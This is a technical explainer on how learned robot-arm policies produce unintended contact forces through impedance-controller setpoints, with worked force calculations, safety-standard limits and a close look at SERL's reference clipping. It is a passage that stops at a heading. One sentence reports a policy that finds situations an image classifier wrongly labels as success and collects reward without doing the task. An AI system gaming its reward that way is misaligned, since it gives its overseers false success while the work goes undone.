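# How learned robot policies produce unintended forces through impedance setpoints and clipped actions

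## How an arm turns a position command into a force

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes contact forces) to its next command. On many robot arms, that command is the position where the gripper or a single joint should go next, called the setpoint or target. A second piece of software, the low-level controller, converts the setpoint into motor torques. Many laboratories use a controller that makes the arm behave as though a spring joined its hand to the target. This suits learning well, but when a table or the wall of a socket stops the arm short of its target, the spring stays stretched and the arm keeps pushing. A policy can therefore press hard on something while staying within every limit on position and speed. Most of the evidence comes from engineering papers and laboratory tests, not accident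 reports. Some of those papers report measured forces, some report forces inferred from the stretch of the spring, and some only warn of the effect.

### Two layers of control

The division between a slow planner and a fast controller is older than robot learning. In *Impedance Control* (1985), which set out the spring-like approach, Hogan assumed a high-level supervisor that plans the movement and a real-time controller that acts on the hardware. A learned policy now takes the supervisor's place. In *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robot arms on real hardware, Luo, Hu and colleagues describe a policy that sends targets 10 times a second to a controller running 1,000 times a second, so 100 controller cycles pass before the policy can revise its command. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023), Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues ran their policies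 at 60 commands a second with a 1,000 Hz controller. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019), Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues used 20 commands a second with a 500 Hz controller.

Between commands, the controller reads the joint sensors and recomputes the torques on every cycle. The target either stays where the policy set it or moves in a straight line from the previous target to the new one, as in the experiments of Martín-Martín and colleagues. At 10 commands a second, if the hand meets an obstacle just after a command arrives, the arm keeps pulling towards the target set before contact for almost a tenth of a second before the policy can react.

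### The impedance law

In its simplest form the controller computes

F = k_p (x_target − x) − k_d v

Here x is the measured position of the hand (the "end effector" in the literature), x_target is the setpoint, and v is the hand's velocity. The difference x_target − x is the setpoint error. The stiffness k_p, in newtons per metre, is the force added per metre of error. The damping k_d, in newton-seconds per metre, resists motion and keeps the arm from oscillating. F is the force the controller tries to produce at the hand. A similar law, using torques and angles, controls the hand's orientation, and practical controllers add terms that cancel the arm's weight and some of its inertial effects. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) compares this behaviour to a rubber band between the hand and the target. The band pulls harder when the target is farther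 away, and if an object is in the way, the hand presses on it with that force.

Published versions differ slightly, which matters when comparing their numbers. Some damp the hand's velocity relative to a moving target instead of its velocity in the room, which makes no difference once the hand and target are at rest. Martín-Martín and colleagues multiply the bracketed terms by the arm's effective inertia at the hand, so their k_p sets an acceleration per metre of error, not a force in newtons per metre.

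Hogan's argument for such a law starts from the physical constraint that a robot can impose either a force or a motion on its surroundings along any one direction, but not both. Objects generally take force as an input and respond by moving or staying still. The robot should therefore do the reverse, taking displacement as an input and responding with force. A mechanical system that does this is called an impedance, and a spring is the simplest example. The controller sets the relation between displacement and force, and the actual value of each depends on the contact.

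The commanded position therefore need not be a place the hand can reach. It could be two centimetres inside a steel block, for example. Hogan called the commanded position the virtual position. A later handbook chapter, *Impedance and Interaction Control*, explains that a virtual trajectory determines which way the robot will push or pull and does not have to be physically realizable.

Motors sit at the joints, so the controller still has to convert F into joint torques. It uses the Jacobian J, the matrix that gives the hand's velocity from the joint velocities: v = J q̇, where q̇ lists the joint velocities. Leaving friction aside, the mechanical power must come out the same at the hand and at the joints, so F · v = τ · q̇, where τ lists the joint torques. Substituting for v gives

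τ = Jᵀ F

with Jᵀ the transpose of the Jacobian. For a single joint turning a straight link half a metre long, a push of 20 N at right angles to the link takes a torque of 10 N·m. The handbook chapter points out that this conversion is well defined in every posture of the arm, and that the whole scheme needs no force sensor. Joint positions and velocities are enough. The controller produces a contact force without anything in the loop having to measure it.

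### A worked example

If the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the policy places the target 20 mm below a rigid tabletop, the hand descends, touches the table and stops. Its velocity is then zero, so the damping term is zero, and the setpoint error of 0.02 m produces a force of F = 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 N. The hand presses on the table with this force for as long as the target stays where it is. In free air, the hand would have moved until the error was nearly gone, but the table blocks that motion. Doubling either the stiffness or the target's depth below the tabletop doubles the force.

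A soft surface takes up part of the displacement. If the surface has stiffness k_e and the target lies a distance d below its undisturbed level, the arm and the surface act as two springs in series, and the force is d × k_p k_e / (k_p + k_e). On a foam pad with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the hand would sink 10 mm and press with 10 N.

This calculation leaves out the impact force, the brief peak when a moving arm strikes something, which depends on the arm's speed and mass and on how hard the surface is. It also gives the force that the controller commands, which can differ from the force at the table. Inertial forces disappear once the arm is still, but dry friction in the joints may remain, according to the handbook chapter. A contact force calculated from stiffness and setpoint error is therefore an estimate, usually a good one, and a force sensor at the wrist or under the table might read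 a few newtons more or less.

*Virtual model control for compliant reaching under uncertainties* (2026) describes a different virtual mechanism, in which a constant force pulls an imaginary cart and a spring and damper connect the cart to the hand. If an obstacle stops the hand, the total force cannot exceed the pull on the cart. The force from an ordinary setpoint has no such limit unless an engineer adds one.

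### Why policies rarely command torques

A policy can send torques straight to the motors, as early work with deep networks often did, but it then has to learn the arm's geometry and dynamics along with the task. Aljalbout and colleagues compared 13 kinds of command on a seven-joint Franka Panda arm, training more than 250 policies in simulation to reach for points and to push a wooden box across a table. In the pushing task, the torque policies succeeded in 40% of simulated trials on average, though results varied widely between training runs. The averages for the other twelve kinds were between 86% and 100%. The torque policies did learn to solve the task with much longer training, but none was safe to run on the real robot. Even with several penalties and a higher command rate, they remained too jerky or aggressive for a task in which the hand works close to a rigid table.

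Martín-Martín and colleagues found much the same in simulation, where their torque policies did not even learn to pass through four points in empty space. They also found that policies trained to command hand positions on one robot could follow the path on another make of robot without retraining, but policies that commanded joints could not. Hand-position commands transfer because the controller handles the details of each arm.

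Impedance control also helps keep contact stable. According to the handbook chapter, an arm that exactly imitates a spring and damper attached to a fixed target is passive, meaning it can never give out more energy than it has taken in, and it remains stable against any object that is also passive. Real controllers compute in discrete steps, which weakens this guarantee. In principle the guarantee holds at any stiffness, so an arm can be stable and still press hard on what it touches.

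Martín-Martín and colleagues state that torque commands are safer than position or velocity commands in unstructured surroundings, because the torques the policy requests limit the force the robot can apply. A setpoint interface lacks that limit. The pressing force depends on how far the target lies from the hand, and a policy that outputs positions may not represent that distance as a force.

### Absolute targets, delta actions and clipping

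With absolute targets, the policy's output specifies a position. Software scales the raw output, typically a number between −1 and 1 for each axis or joint, to the full permitted range, so a single command can put the target at the far end of that range. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 300 mm away immediately commands a force of 300 N. In free space, this makes the arm lunge. *Virtual model control for compliant reaching under uncertainties* moves the target gradually over long distances to limit the gap between arm and target, and therefore the force. Aljalbout and colleagues found that policies using absolute joint positions continually violated the robot's motion constraints, such as those on acceleration and jerk, and that their success at pushing fell from 87% in simulation to 4% on the real arm.

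A delta action specifies a small step rather than a target position, and the force it can produce depends on where the step starts. One version adds the step to the measured position, so each new target lies at most one step from the hand at the moment of the command. With a largest step of 5 mm and a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the spring then exerts no more than 5 N. The other version adds the step to the previous target. If contact has stopped the arm, successive steps can move the target ever farther from the hand, which is called windup. Aljalbout and colleagues measured larger gaps between target and robot with this second version, but they also found that it made simulated motion match real motion more closely. When they replayed in simulation the joint-position steps recorded on the real robot, the simulated arm deviated from the real one by 0.03 radians on average, compared with 0.45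 radians for steps that started from the measured position.

Clipping replaces any value outside a range with the nearest value inside it, so with limits of −1 and 1, an output of 1.7 becomes 1. Engineers apply it at several points in the chain, with different effects on force. Clipping the policy's output limits the size of one command, and an output that stays at the limit over many steps is an example of action saturation. Clipping the setpoint to a workspace boundary, often a software box around the work area, limits where the target can be, but the target can still be well inside a table within the box. Aljalbout and colleagues clipped their delta targets to the robot's limits in this way and noted that this can make targets collect at the borders of the range. Only reference clipping acts directly on the setpoint error. It keeps the setpoint within a fixed distance of the measured position,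 which caps the spring's force at the stiffness times that distance.

### What it means to exploit the controller

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A reward function scores the results of the policy's actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score over time. A force that the reward function leaves out lowers the score only if it spoils the task. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the commands in recorded demonstrations, often given by a person steering the robot remotely. If the demonstrator pressed on a part by holding the target position below its surface, the recorded commands contain that offset, and the policy can learn it without any label marking it as force.

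Researchers in this area use the word "exploit" loosely. Martín-Martín and colleagues write that a policy exploits its adjustable stiffness to reach each point on a path, meaning only that the policy makes good use of that stiffness. Luo and colleagues use "exploitation" for a fault in which a policy may find situations that an image classifier wrongly labels as successes, and so collect reward without doing the task. When a policy presses on something through its setpoint, the term can cover three situations that call for different remedies.

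Deliberate force comes from setpoint error that someone introduces because the task needs pressure. In *PanTact* (2026), a system that lets a robot use any suitable part of its body for contact, the controller shifts each contact target beneath the object's surface. The shift depends on a nominal pressing force and a design stiffness, and has an upper bound. With a design stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a designer who wants 10 N would place the target 10 mm deep. The actual force still depends on how well the real arm matches the design stiffness.

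Ignored force arises when the training objective does not include force. If the reward depends only on whether a connector ends up in its socket, a target 5 mm past the end of the socket and one 50 mm past it earn the same reward as long as both seat the connector, so training does not favor the gentler target. Luo and colleagues warn in general terms that a policy can set targets with physically undesirable consequences, and that a target far from the arm's current pose can cause a hard collision or damage.

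Rewarded force is force beyond what the task needs that a policy applies because it raises the score. A reward for finishing quickly could cause it if pushing harder seats a part sooner. A reward for staying in contact could also cause it if pressing hard is the surest way to keep touching the surface. When Martín-Martín and colleagues trained policies to wipe a table, they gave a small reward for staying in contact and penalized forces above 40 N, the real robot's payload.

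High force alone does not show that training rewarded a policy for producing it. When Martín-Martín and colleagues trained simulated arms to open a door, policies with a fixed high stiffness succeeded about as often as those with a medium stiffness but earned less reward, because they pushed harder and the reward function penalised excess force. The stiff controller made high force easy to produce and hard to avoid. To establish that a policy presses hard because the reward favours it, one has to examine the reward terms or, better, train the same policy again with a penalty on force and see what changes.

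## Why limits on position and speed do not limit contact force

Robot makers let users restrict what an arm does, whatever policy is running on it. On the Franka Research 3, the successor to the Panda arm used in several of the experiments described above, these restrictions cover position and speed. Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) lists the monitoring functions that meet a machinery safety standard. They check whether the flange, elbow, wrist and tool stay within a chosen region, how fast those points move, how far and how fast each joint turns, and whether the arm stays still when it should. None of them checks force. The ordinary control software estimates the force on the hand and passes it to the user's program, but that estimate is not safety-rated. An arm pressing on a table with 100 N can therefore satisfy every check on the list, including the one for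 standing still.

### The force from an arm at rest

The formula given earlier for pressing on a soft surface follows from a balance of forces. Suppose the target lies a depth d below the undeformed surface, and the hand comes to rest after pushing the surface down by a distance x. The setpoint error is then d − x, so the controller pushes down with k_p (d − x), and the surface, of stiffness k_e, pushes back equally hard:

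k_p (d − x) = k_e x

Solving for x gives x = d k_p / (k_p + k_e), and the steady contact force, k_e x, is

F = d k_p k_e / (k_p + k_e)

The hand's speed is zero here, which is below any speed limit. Its measured position is also allowed, because the hand is at the surface, where the task requires it to be. A position monitor could in principle look for the distance x by which the surface gives way, but x is tiny on hard materials. With k_p = 1,000 N/m, a target 20 mm deep and a metal surface of 10 million N/m, x is about two thousandths of a millimetre. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) lists a worst-case accuracy of 50 mm for the arm's safety-rated position.

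The table below gives the force for three controller stiffnesses. The highest, 3,000 N/m, is the top of the adjustable range on the Franka datasheet, which starts at 10 N/m. The steel columns assume a rigid surface, so the force is k_p d. For foam, the table uses a figure from Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022). *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* approximates the hardest part of a commercial robot cover as a spring of 3,000 N/m that can compress by 16 mm.

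| Target depth | 300 N/m, foam | 300 N/m, steel | 1,000 N/m, foam | 1,000 N/m, steel | 3,000 N/m, foam | 3,000 N/m, steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 1.4 N | 1.5 N | 3.8 N | 5 N | 7.5 N | 15 N |
| 20 mm | 5.5 N | 6 N | 15 N | 20 N | 30 N | 60 N |
| 50 mm | 13.6 N | 15 N | 37.5 N | 50 N | 102 N | 150 N |

The 102 N entry is higher than the 75 N the formula gives. A force of 75 N would compress the foam by 25 mm, but the foam goes flat after 16 mm. The remaining 34 mm of setpoint error then acts against whatever is behind the foam, here assumed to be rigid. In the rest of the table, the foam reduces the force most when the controller is stiff. With a 300 N/m controller, the arm's spring takes up nearly all the displacement, so the foam makes little difference.

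The forces in the table differ by a factor of about 110, although the arm is motionless in every case. Limits on the target restrict d only loosely, because a workspace box may extend below the surface and steps measured from the previous target can add up.

### The force of the first blow

Speed matters before the arm comes to rest, because a moving arm has kinetic energy to lose. How much depends on its effective mass, the mass that the arm presents at the point of contact in the direction of motion. This is usually less than the arm's total weight and changes with its posture. If an effective mass m moving at speed v strikes an object that cannot move away, and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the kinetic energy goes into compressing that spring:

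½ m v² = F² / (2k), so F = v √(m k)

An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg, moving at 0.1 m/s, produces an impact force of about 55 N when the contact stiffness is 100,000 N/m. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) gives roughly that stiffness for the human upper jaw. The surface deforms by about half a millimetre, and the force peaks less than 9 milliseconds after contact. In crash tests with a 14 kg lightweight arm, Haddadin and colleagues recorded a similarly short impact peak of 6 to 10 milliseconds when the arm struck a dummy's head at 2 m/s. A policy that sends 10 commands a second cannot react to an impact this short.

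A speed limit reduces impact force, but converting it to a limit in newtons requires knowing the mass and the stiffness. At the same 0.1 m/s, the 3 kg arm would strike the foam in the table with less than 10 N, while an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg would strike the harder surface with about 122 N. A robot running a learned policy among unfamiliar objects may touch both surfaces on the same day.

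The formula also leaves out the force the motors apply during the impact. If the target already lies beyond the surface, the controller keeps pushing while the arm decelerates. A constant push of 20 N, with no damping, would raise the peak force in the first example from 55 N to about 78 N. The 20 N would remain after the arm came to rest.

### How safety standards divide the problem

The standards for robots that work beside people also distinguish a blow from a sustained push. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, set limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in their review of these rules, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, that the rules now form Annex M of the February 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), with the core methods unchanged.

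Under these rules, transient contact is an impact lasting less than half a second. Quasi-static contact is slower and sustained, as when a robot traps a hand against a table and keeps pressing. The quasi-static limits draw on a University of Mainz study that measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. The transient limits are at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) takes its limits for the back of the hand from the 2025 edition, using 140 N for quasi-static contact and 280 N for transient contact.

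These limits protect people from pain, but equipment may need much lower limits. Luo and colleagues warn that an overly stiff controller might bend the pins of a circuit-board component during insertion.

The specification also turns a force limit into a speed limit:

v ≤ (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here m_R is the robot's effective mass, and m_H and k are the effective mass and stiffness of the body part. If the person cannot recoil, m_H is effectively infinite and the expression reduces to v ≤ F_max / √(k m_R), which is the impact formula above solved for speed. Using the specification's hand stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an effective mass of 15 kg for a UR10e arm, Svarny and colleagues calculate a permissible speed of 0.26 m/s for the 280 N limit and 0.13 m/s for the 140 N limit that applies to clamping.

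Approaching slowly does not limit how hard an arm under impedance control keeps pressing after contact. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a collision between two masses with no external force acting on them. This leaves out the motors' force after contact begins, which is large when an impedance controller has a distant target. If k_p is 3,000 N/m and the target lies 50 mm past the surface of a hand resting on a table, the arm could arrive at 0.01 m/s and the contact force would still settle at about 144 N, above the quasi-static limit.

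Even for impacts, the formula gives a rough estimate of the force. For *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa down onto a force gauge more than 400 times each, at speeds from 0.2 to 0.4 m/s. The measured impact forces varied by more than 100% within the workspace, and were generally lower farther from the base and higher up. The specification's formula overestimated the force in some places and underestimated it in others. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) reports a similar comparison for contacts in which the struck object could not move. Under one reading of the specification, the calculated force was more than 100 N below the measured force for two arms at one test position.

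One problem is that the specification lets engineers estimate the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, which gives the same value in every posture. Zanella and colleagues point out that the true effective mass can be higher or lower. Where it is higher, the calculated speed limit is too high.

### What does bound a steady push

Reference clipping limits the steady contact force regardless of the surface material. At a controller stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a 10 mm limit on position error caps that force at 10 N.

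Some industrial controllers treat a large gap between the commanded and actual path as a fault. Rustler and colleagues report that the UR10e's internal safety controller can interrupt a task when the arm deviates from its trajectory or the motor current passes a threshold. An impedance controller allows the deviation by design, so its user has to add such a limit.

The same bound can also be expressed in terms of energy. The controller's virtual spring stores ½ k_p e², where k_p is the stiffness and e is the setpoint error. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and an error of 20 mm, that is 0.2 joules, about 13 times the kinetic energy of the 3 kg arm in the impact example. Limiting kinetic energy, which is another way of limiting speed, does not limit this stored energy. Zanella and colleagues describe controllers that cap the kinetic and stored energy by adjusting the stiffness. They also warn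 that a passive system is not necessarily safe, because it can store enough energy to release it dangerously fast.

#### The torque ceiling of a Franka arm

If nothing limits the setpoint error, the motors' torque limits eventually cap the contact force. A joint with maximum torque τ_max can support a force of at most τ_max / r, where the lever arm r is the perpendicular distance from the joint's axis to the line along which the hand pushes. The first joint to reach its torque limit sets the maximum force for the whole arm.

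Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists torque limits of 87 N·m for each of the first four joints of the Franka Research 3 and 12 N·m for each of the last three. When the arm's links all lie in one vertical plane and the gripper points and presses straight down half a metre in front of the shoulder joint, the shoulder could support 87 / 0.5 = 174 N. Joint 6, in the wrist, is 88 mm from the gripper's axis and could support 12 / 0.088 = 136 N. The elbow's lever arm is too short to reduce the limit further, so the maximum contact force is about 136 N. At 0.7 m from the shoulder joint, the shoulder's torque limit reduces that maximum to about 124 N.

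A sideways push in the same plane can reach only 57 N with the standard gripper attached, because the fingertips are about 21 cm below joint 6. All these estimates ignore friction and the weight of the arm, which adds to a downward push and reduces an upward one.

The ceiling for a downward push is close to the 140 N that the standard allows on the back of the hand, and more than twice the highest force in the table for a controller with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. This ceiling may keep the arm from crushing a steel fixture, but it offers little protection to a connector. The arm can also reach this force quickly. Franka's interface limits changes in commanded torque to 1,000 N·m per second, so joint 6 can go from zero to its full 12 N·m in 12 milliseconds. The shoulder needs 87 milliseconds to reach its full torque, which is still less than the 100 milliseconds between commands at 10 Hz.

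In some postures, joint torque limits do not usefully limit contact force. When an arm is almost straight and pushes along its own length, the lever arms shrink towards zero and the possible force grows without limit. Haddadin and colleagues modelled their lightweight arm as rigid and calculated the force it could exert while slowly clamping a person's head. The force could exceed 660 N, their figure for fracture of the upper jaw, starting more than 27 cm before full extension. They recommended detecting the collision from the joint torques, and calculated that a threshold of 10% of maximum torque would shrink this dangerous region to about 2 cm. These results come from calculations and simulations, and no one measured such forces on a person.

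#### Stopping on a measured force

A stop triggered by measured or estimated force responds to the contact itself, so it requires no information about the target or the surface. In their 2022 tests, Svarny and colleagues used a KUKA iiwa that stopped when the external torque on any joint exceeded 10 N·m, which corresponds to a push of 20 N with a lever arm of half a metre. They also used a UR10e with two of its factory safety presets, which limited the force at the tool to 120 N and 250 N. In their 2020 measurements, which used the 120 N preset, they found that the UR10e never kept clamping after the impact.

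Such a stop acts only after the force has passed the threshold, and the arm then needs time to halt. The two UR10e presets allow stopping times of 300 milliseconds and one second. The threshold must also be higher than the forces the task needs, and for a tight insertion the margin may be small. In experiments by Rustler and colleagues, the UR10e sometimes shut itself down before their own software could respond to a collision, even at its least restrictive setting. To finish the experiments, they had to put 30 mm of foam on the force gauge, which lowered the measured forces by about 20%.

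For learned policies, Luo and colleagues add that force sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate, and that knowing the force threshold does not determine how the robot should move to stay below it while the policy is still learning. This objection is strongest during training, when frequent stops interrupt data collection, and weaker against keeping a force stop as a backup to a limit on setpoint error.

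### Why a soft controller is not enough

Lowering the stiffness is easy to do and reduces the force in every row of the table. But the force is the stiffness multiplied by the target's distance past the surface, and a policy with unrestricted targets controls that distance. At 300 N/m, a target 50 cm past a rigid surface produces 150 N, the same as a target 5 cm past it at 3,000 N/m. The Franka arm's reach of 855 mm leaves room for a 50 cm displacement.

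In *SHaRe-RL*, which describes a system for learning to assemble industrial connectors, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) criticize methods in which a policy learns to adjust its own stiffness. They write that lower stiffness alone cannot prevent unbounded contact forces when the policy issues large setpoints. They give no measurement of their own to support this, and on a real arm "unbounded" means up to the torque ceiling. The claim still follows from the arithmetic, because the controller's spring force is the stiffness multiplied by the distance between the arm and its setpoint. Haddadin and colleagues reached a related conclusion about clamping by robots in general. They found that stiffness does not determine the worst case, because a robot without collision detection raises its motor torque to follow the planned path.

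Training could also cancel much of the benefit of a softer controller. Suppose a connector takes 20 N to seat. With a controller stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the policy has to place its target 20 mm past the point where the connector stops. At 300 N/m, it has to place the target 67 mm past that point. If the reward depends only on seating the connector, training will favor the deeper target, and the force on the connector will still be 20 N. A designer who chose the softer controller for safety therefore gains less than the drop in stiffness suggests.

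A soft controller is also less accurate. If joint friction is equivalent to 5 N at the hand, the arm can stall up to 17 mm short of its target at a stiffness of 300 N/m, compared with less than 2 mm at 3,000 N/m. Luo and colleagues reject simply reducing the stiffness for this reason. A softer controller does little to reduce the initial impact, which depends mainly on the arm's effective mass and the hardness of what it hits. Haddadin and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which softening the joints of an already flexible arm only slightly reduced the impact on a rigid object such as a head.

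Low stiffness slows the rise of the force after contact. If the target keeps moving into a rigid surface at 0.05 m/s, the force grows by 15 N per second at 300 N/m and by 150 N per second at 3,000 N/m. A stop set at 20 N would trigger after about 1.3 seconds at the lower stiffness and 0.13 seconds at the higher. If the target kept advancing during a stopping time of 300 milliseconds, the force could rise by another 4.5 N at the lower stiffness or 45 N at the higher.

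## SERL and SHaRe-RL: targets set beyond a hard surface

Softening the controller reduces accuracy, and a distant target can still produce a large force. SERL, a package for training robot arms on real hardware, instead keeps the controller stiff and limits how far the target can get ahead of the arm. Luo and colleagues warn about distant targets but report no accident or force measurement to support the warning.

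SERL's policies can press hard on a surface. Each action sets a target one step in position and orientation from the hand's current pose, which can put the target beyond the surface, and the reward does not discourage pressing. The reward for inserting a component into a circuit board depends on where the hand ends up, while the rewards for routing a cable and moving objects between bins come from an image classifier that detects success. The policy does receive force and torque readings, and could learn to use them where they help it finish the task.

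### The test against a table

To check the controller, Luo and colleagues logged the height of the hand during two commanded movements. Each log has four traces: the original target, a smoothed version of it, the clipped target that the spring pulls towards, and the measured position. In the first movement, the original target kept descending after the hand came down on a hard table, but the clipped target did not follow it. The second was a fast movement through free space, and the clipping did not block it.

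The controller clips the reference on every cycle to keep |e| ≤ Δ, where e is the setpoint error and Δ is the largest error allowed. In free space, the clipped target moves just ahead of the hand. When a table stops the hand, the clipped target stops too, and the spring force stays at k_pΔ however far down the original target goes.

The logs contain positions but no force readings. Multiplying the stiffness by the gap between the clipped target and the hand would give an estimate of the contact force, but the test provides no measurement to check it against. The test also covered only the controller's response to a chosen command, so it did not show that a trained policy had learned to press.

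### What the published bound guarantees

Luo and colleagues give this upper bound on the force from the spring and damper:

F ≤ k_pΔ + 2k_dΔf

Here f is the frequency of the fast loop, 1,000 Hz in SERL. The first term is the force of the spring at its greatest permitted stretch. The second comes from the damping, which in SERL's version of the impedance law acts on the rate of change of the setpoint error. At worst, the error could jump from Δ on one side of the hand to Δ on the other within one cycle, a change of 2Δ in 1/f seconds, or a rate of 2Δf.

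Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, Δ is 5 mm and the damping is about 63 N·s/m, which critically damps a 1 kg mass on such a spring. The spring term is then 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 N, and the damping term is 2 × 63 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 630 N. The bound is useless as a guarantee about every instant at these settings, because the total of 635 N is more than four times the 136 N that the Franka's joint torques allowed in the downward push calculated earlier.

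The arm is very unlikely to produce a force near 630 N, because the error would have to change at 10 metres per second. SERL smooths the target before the fast loop receives it, which makes such a fast change harder to produce. The Franka also limits torque changes to 1,000 N·m per second, so each joint can add only 1 N·m per millisecond, or about 2 N at the hand for a joint half a metre away.

Many controllers avoid the problem by damping only the hand's measured velocity. *CRISP* (San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source controllers of this kind for learned policies. According to CRISP's online documentation (utiasdsl), the desired velocity is often not set, so the damping term usually contains only the measured velocity. A sudden jump in the target then adds nothing to the damping force. If the hand approaches a table at 0.1 m/s, the damping force is 6.3 N and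 opposes the approach. If the hand rebounds at the same speed, the damping force pushes it back towards the table, and the total force reaches about 11 N with the spring at its limit.

The useful guarantee is therefore the steady-state limit, which here is 5 N from the spring when the arm is at rest. Any feed-forward force, which the controller applies regardless of the error, adds to that 5 N.

Clipping does not remove the initial impact either. In the earlier example, a 3 kg arm moving at 0.1 m/s hit a hard surface with a peak force of about 78 N when the controller kept pushing with 20 N. Cutting the push to 5 N lowers the peak to about 60 N, most of which comes from the arm's momentum. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) likewise guarantees that the controller's gains stay within their permitted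 range, but only tests whether the contact force stays within its limit, because that force depends on the contact.

The SERL controller has a separate limit for each direction along each of the three axes, so an engineer could allow a stronger push sideways than downwards. But if all three axes reach a 5 N limit at once, the combined force is 5 × √3, or about 8.7 N.

### Why the limit sits in the fast loop

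Luo and colleagues reject limiting the policy's own output to steps of at most Δ from the measured position. This would give the same cap, but they say it would make learning too slow. They write that a circuit board may tolerate so little force that Δ has to be very small, usually on the order of micrometres. With steps of at most 100 micrometres, a policy sending 10 commands a second would move the hand at most 1 mm per second. SERL's circuit-board episodes begin anywhere in a region 10 cm across, and crossing it would take at least 1,000 commands.

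With the limit in the fast loop, the policy can still ask for a large step. In free space, the clipped target moves forward as the hand does, over many controller cycles. Luo and colleagues state that clipping will not block this motion as long as

MΔ ≥ |a|max

where M is the number of controller cycles per policy command and |a|max is the largest step the policy can request. M is 100 in SERL, so a Δ of 100 micrometres would permit steps of 10 mm, and a Δ of 5 mm would permit steps of half a metre.

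This condition is too loose because it assumes that the hand can advance by Δ in every cycle, which at 5 mm per millisecond would be 5 metres per second. A real arm has to accelerate under a spring force of at most k_pΔ, which is 5 N with the stiffness used above. With the damping used above, applied to the measured velocity, the hand stops speeding up at about 0.08 m/s, when the damping force equals the spring force. At that speed it moves about 8 mm per policy command instead of 500 mm.

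The controller's test script also indicates that a tight limit on a moderately stiff controller restricts free motion. The script, *test.py*, uses the robot software framework ROS and sets limits of 5 mm and 0.04 radians. It raises the target by 20 mm every 0.2 seconds and includes a note that motion will be slower because the maximum force is limited. SERL's log of the fast free-space movement shows that this slowdown may not matter at some settings.

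The micrometre figure also works only with a much stiffer spring than the one in this example. At 1,000 N/m, an error of 100 micrometres produces 0.1 N, which is too little to overcome the 5 N of joint friction assumed earlier, so the arm would not move. The lower limit on Δ thus depends on friction and on the force the task requires. The connector in the earlier example takes 20 N to seat, so it requires a Δ of at least 20 mm, even if its pins cannot withstand that force during insertion.

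### Accuracy without softness

For a given force cap, an engineer can raise the stiffness and reduce Δ in proportion. Luo and Xu present this as the controller's main advantage in its documentation, *SERL Franka Controllers*, since a high gain then gives accuracy without excess force in contact. A cap of 10 N could come from 1,000 N/m with a Δ of 10 mm or from 3,000 N/m with a Δ of 3.3 mm. With the same joint friction, the stiffer arm would stop closer to its target, as explained earlier.

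San José Pro and colleagues adopted the idea in CRISP, citing SERL's controller. They tested how closely a Franka Research 3 arm reached a target within a safe range of motion. The final position error was 4.73 mm with their ordinary impedance controller and 0.81 mm with the clipped one. The orientation errors were 0.053 and 0.003 radians, respectively. A third controller, which also accounts for the arm's inertia, ended 5.54 mm from the target.

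This gain comes from the higher stiffness that clipping makes acceptable, since clipping itself only reduces the pull of the spring. utiasdsl's *Available controllers* describes the clipped configuration as highly stiff but safe because the error is limited. The same page recommends the ordinary impedance controller as the usual choice because of its behaviour in contact. The CRISP experiment measured accuracy and did not compare contact forces.

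After about 20 minutes of training, SERL's circuit-board policy succeeded in all 100 test trials, as did the policies for the other two tasks. Researchers at the University of Washington used SERL to train a peg-insertion policy in 19 minutes, and it also succeeded in 100 of 100 trials. Luo and colleagues call clipping crucial for tasks with a lot of contact, but they report no ablation, a comparison run without clipping. The results therefore don't show how many of the successes depended on the limit, or how hard the same policies would have pressed without it.

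### What HIL-SERL kept

HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), extended the SERL package to harder tasks by letting a person take over the arm during training to correct it. For tasks involving contact, it kept the same limit on setpoint error and the same command and controller rates. The reward was again a yes-or-no judgement of success, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper actions in grasping tasks. It did not penalize force, unlike the training in FORGE, an assembly system discussed below.

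The task can still penalise force indirectly. When the robot inserts a memory card into a computer motherboard, slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper and the attempt fails, while too little leaves it only partly inserted. A policy that presses too hard therefore loses reward. This penalty disappears when the gripper holds the part firmly and the socket can withstand the load, because pushing hard then succeeds as often as pushing gently.

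After an hour and a half of training, the policy inserted the card in every test trial. The computer started up after the full motherboard assembly, which the researchers take as a sign that training had not damaged the delicate parts. This is practical evidence that the forces stayed tolerable, though it doesn't measure them. Human corrections, as well as clipping, may have protected the parts.

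Two of HIL-SERL's tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, don't use a setpoint. The policy directly commands two components of force and one of torque, which the controller converts to joint torques. No virtual spring pulls the hand toward a target, so there is no setpoint error to clip. The range of the policy's output directly limits the commanded force, but the fast motion can still produce a hard impact.

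### A bounded lead for a moving target

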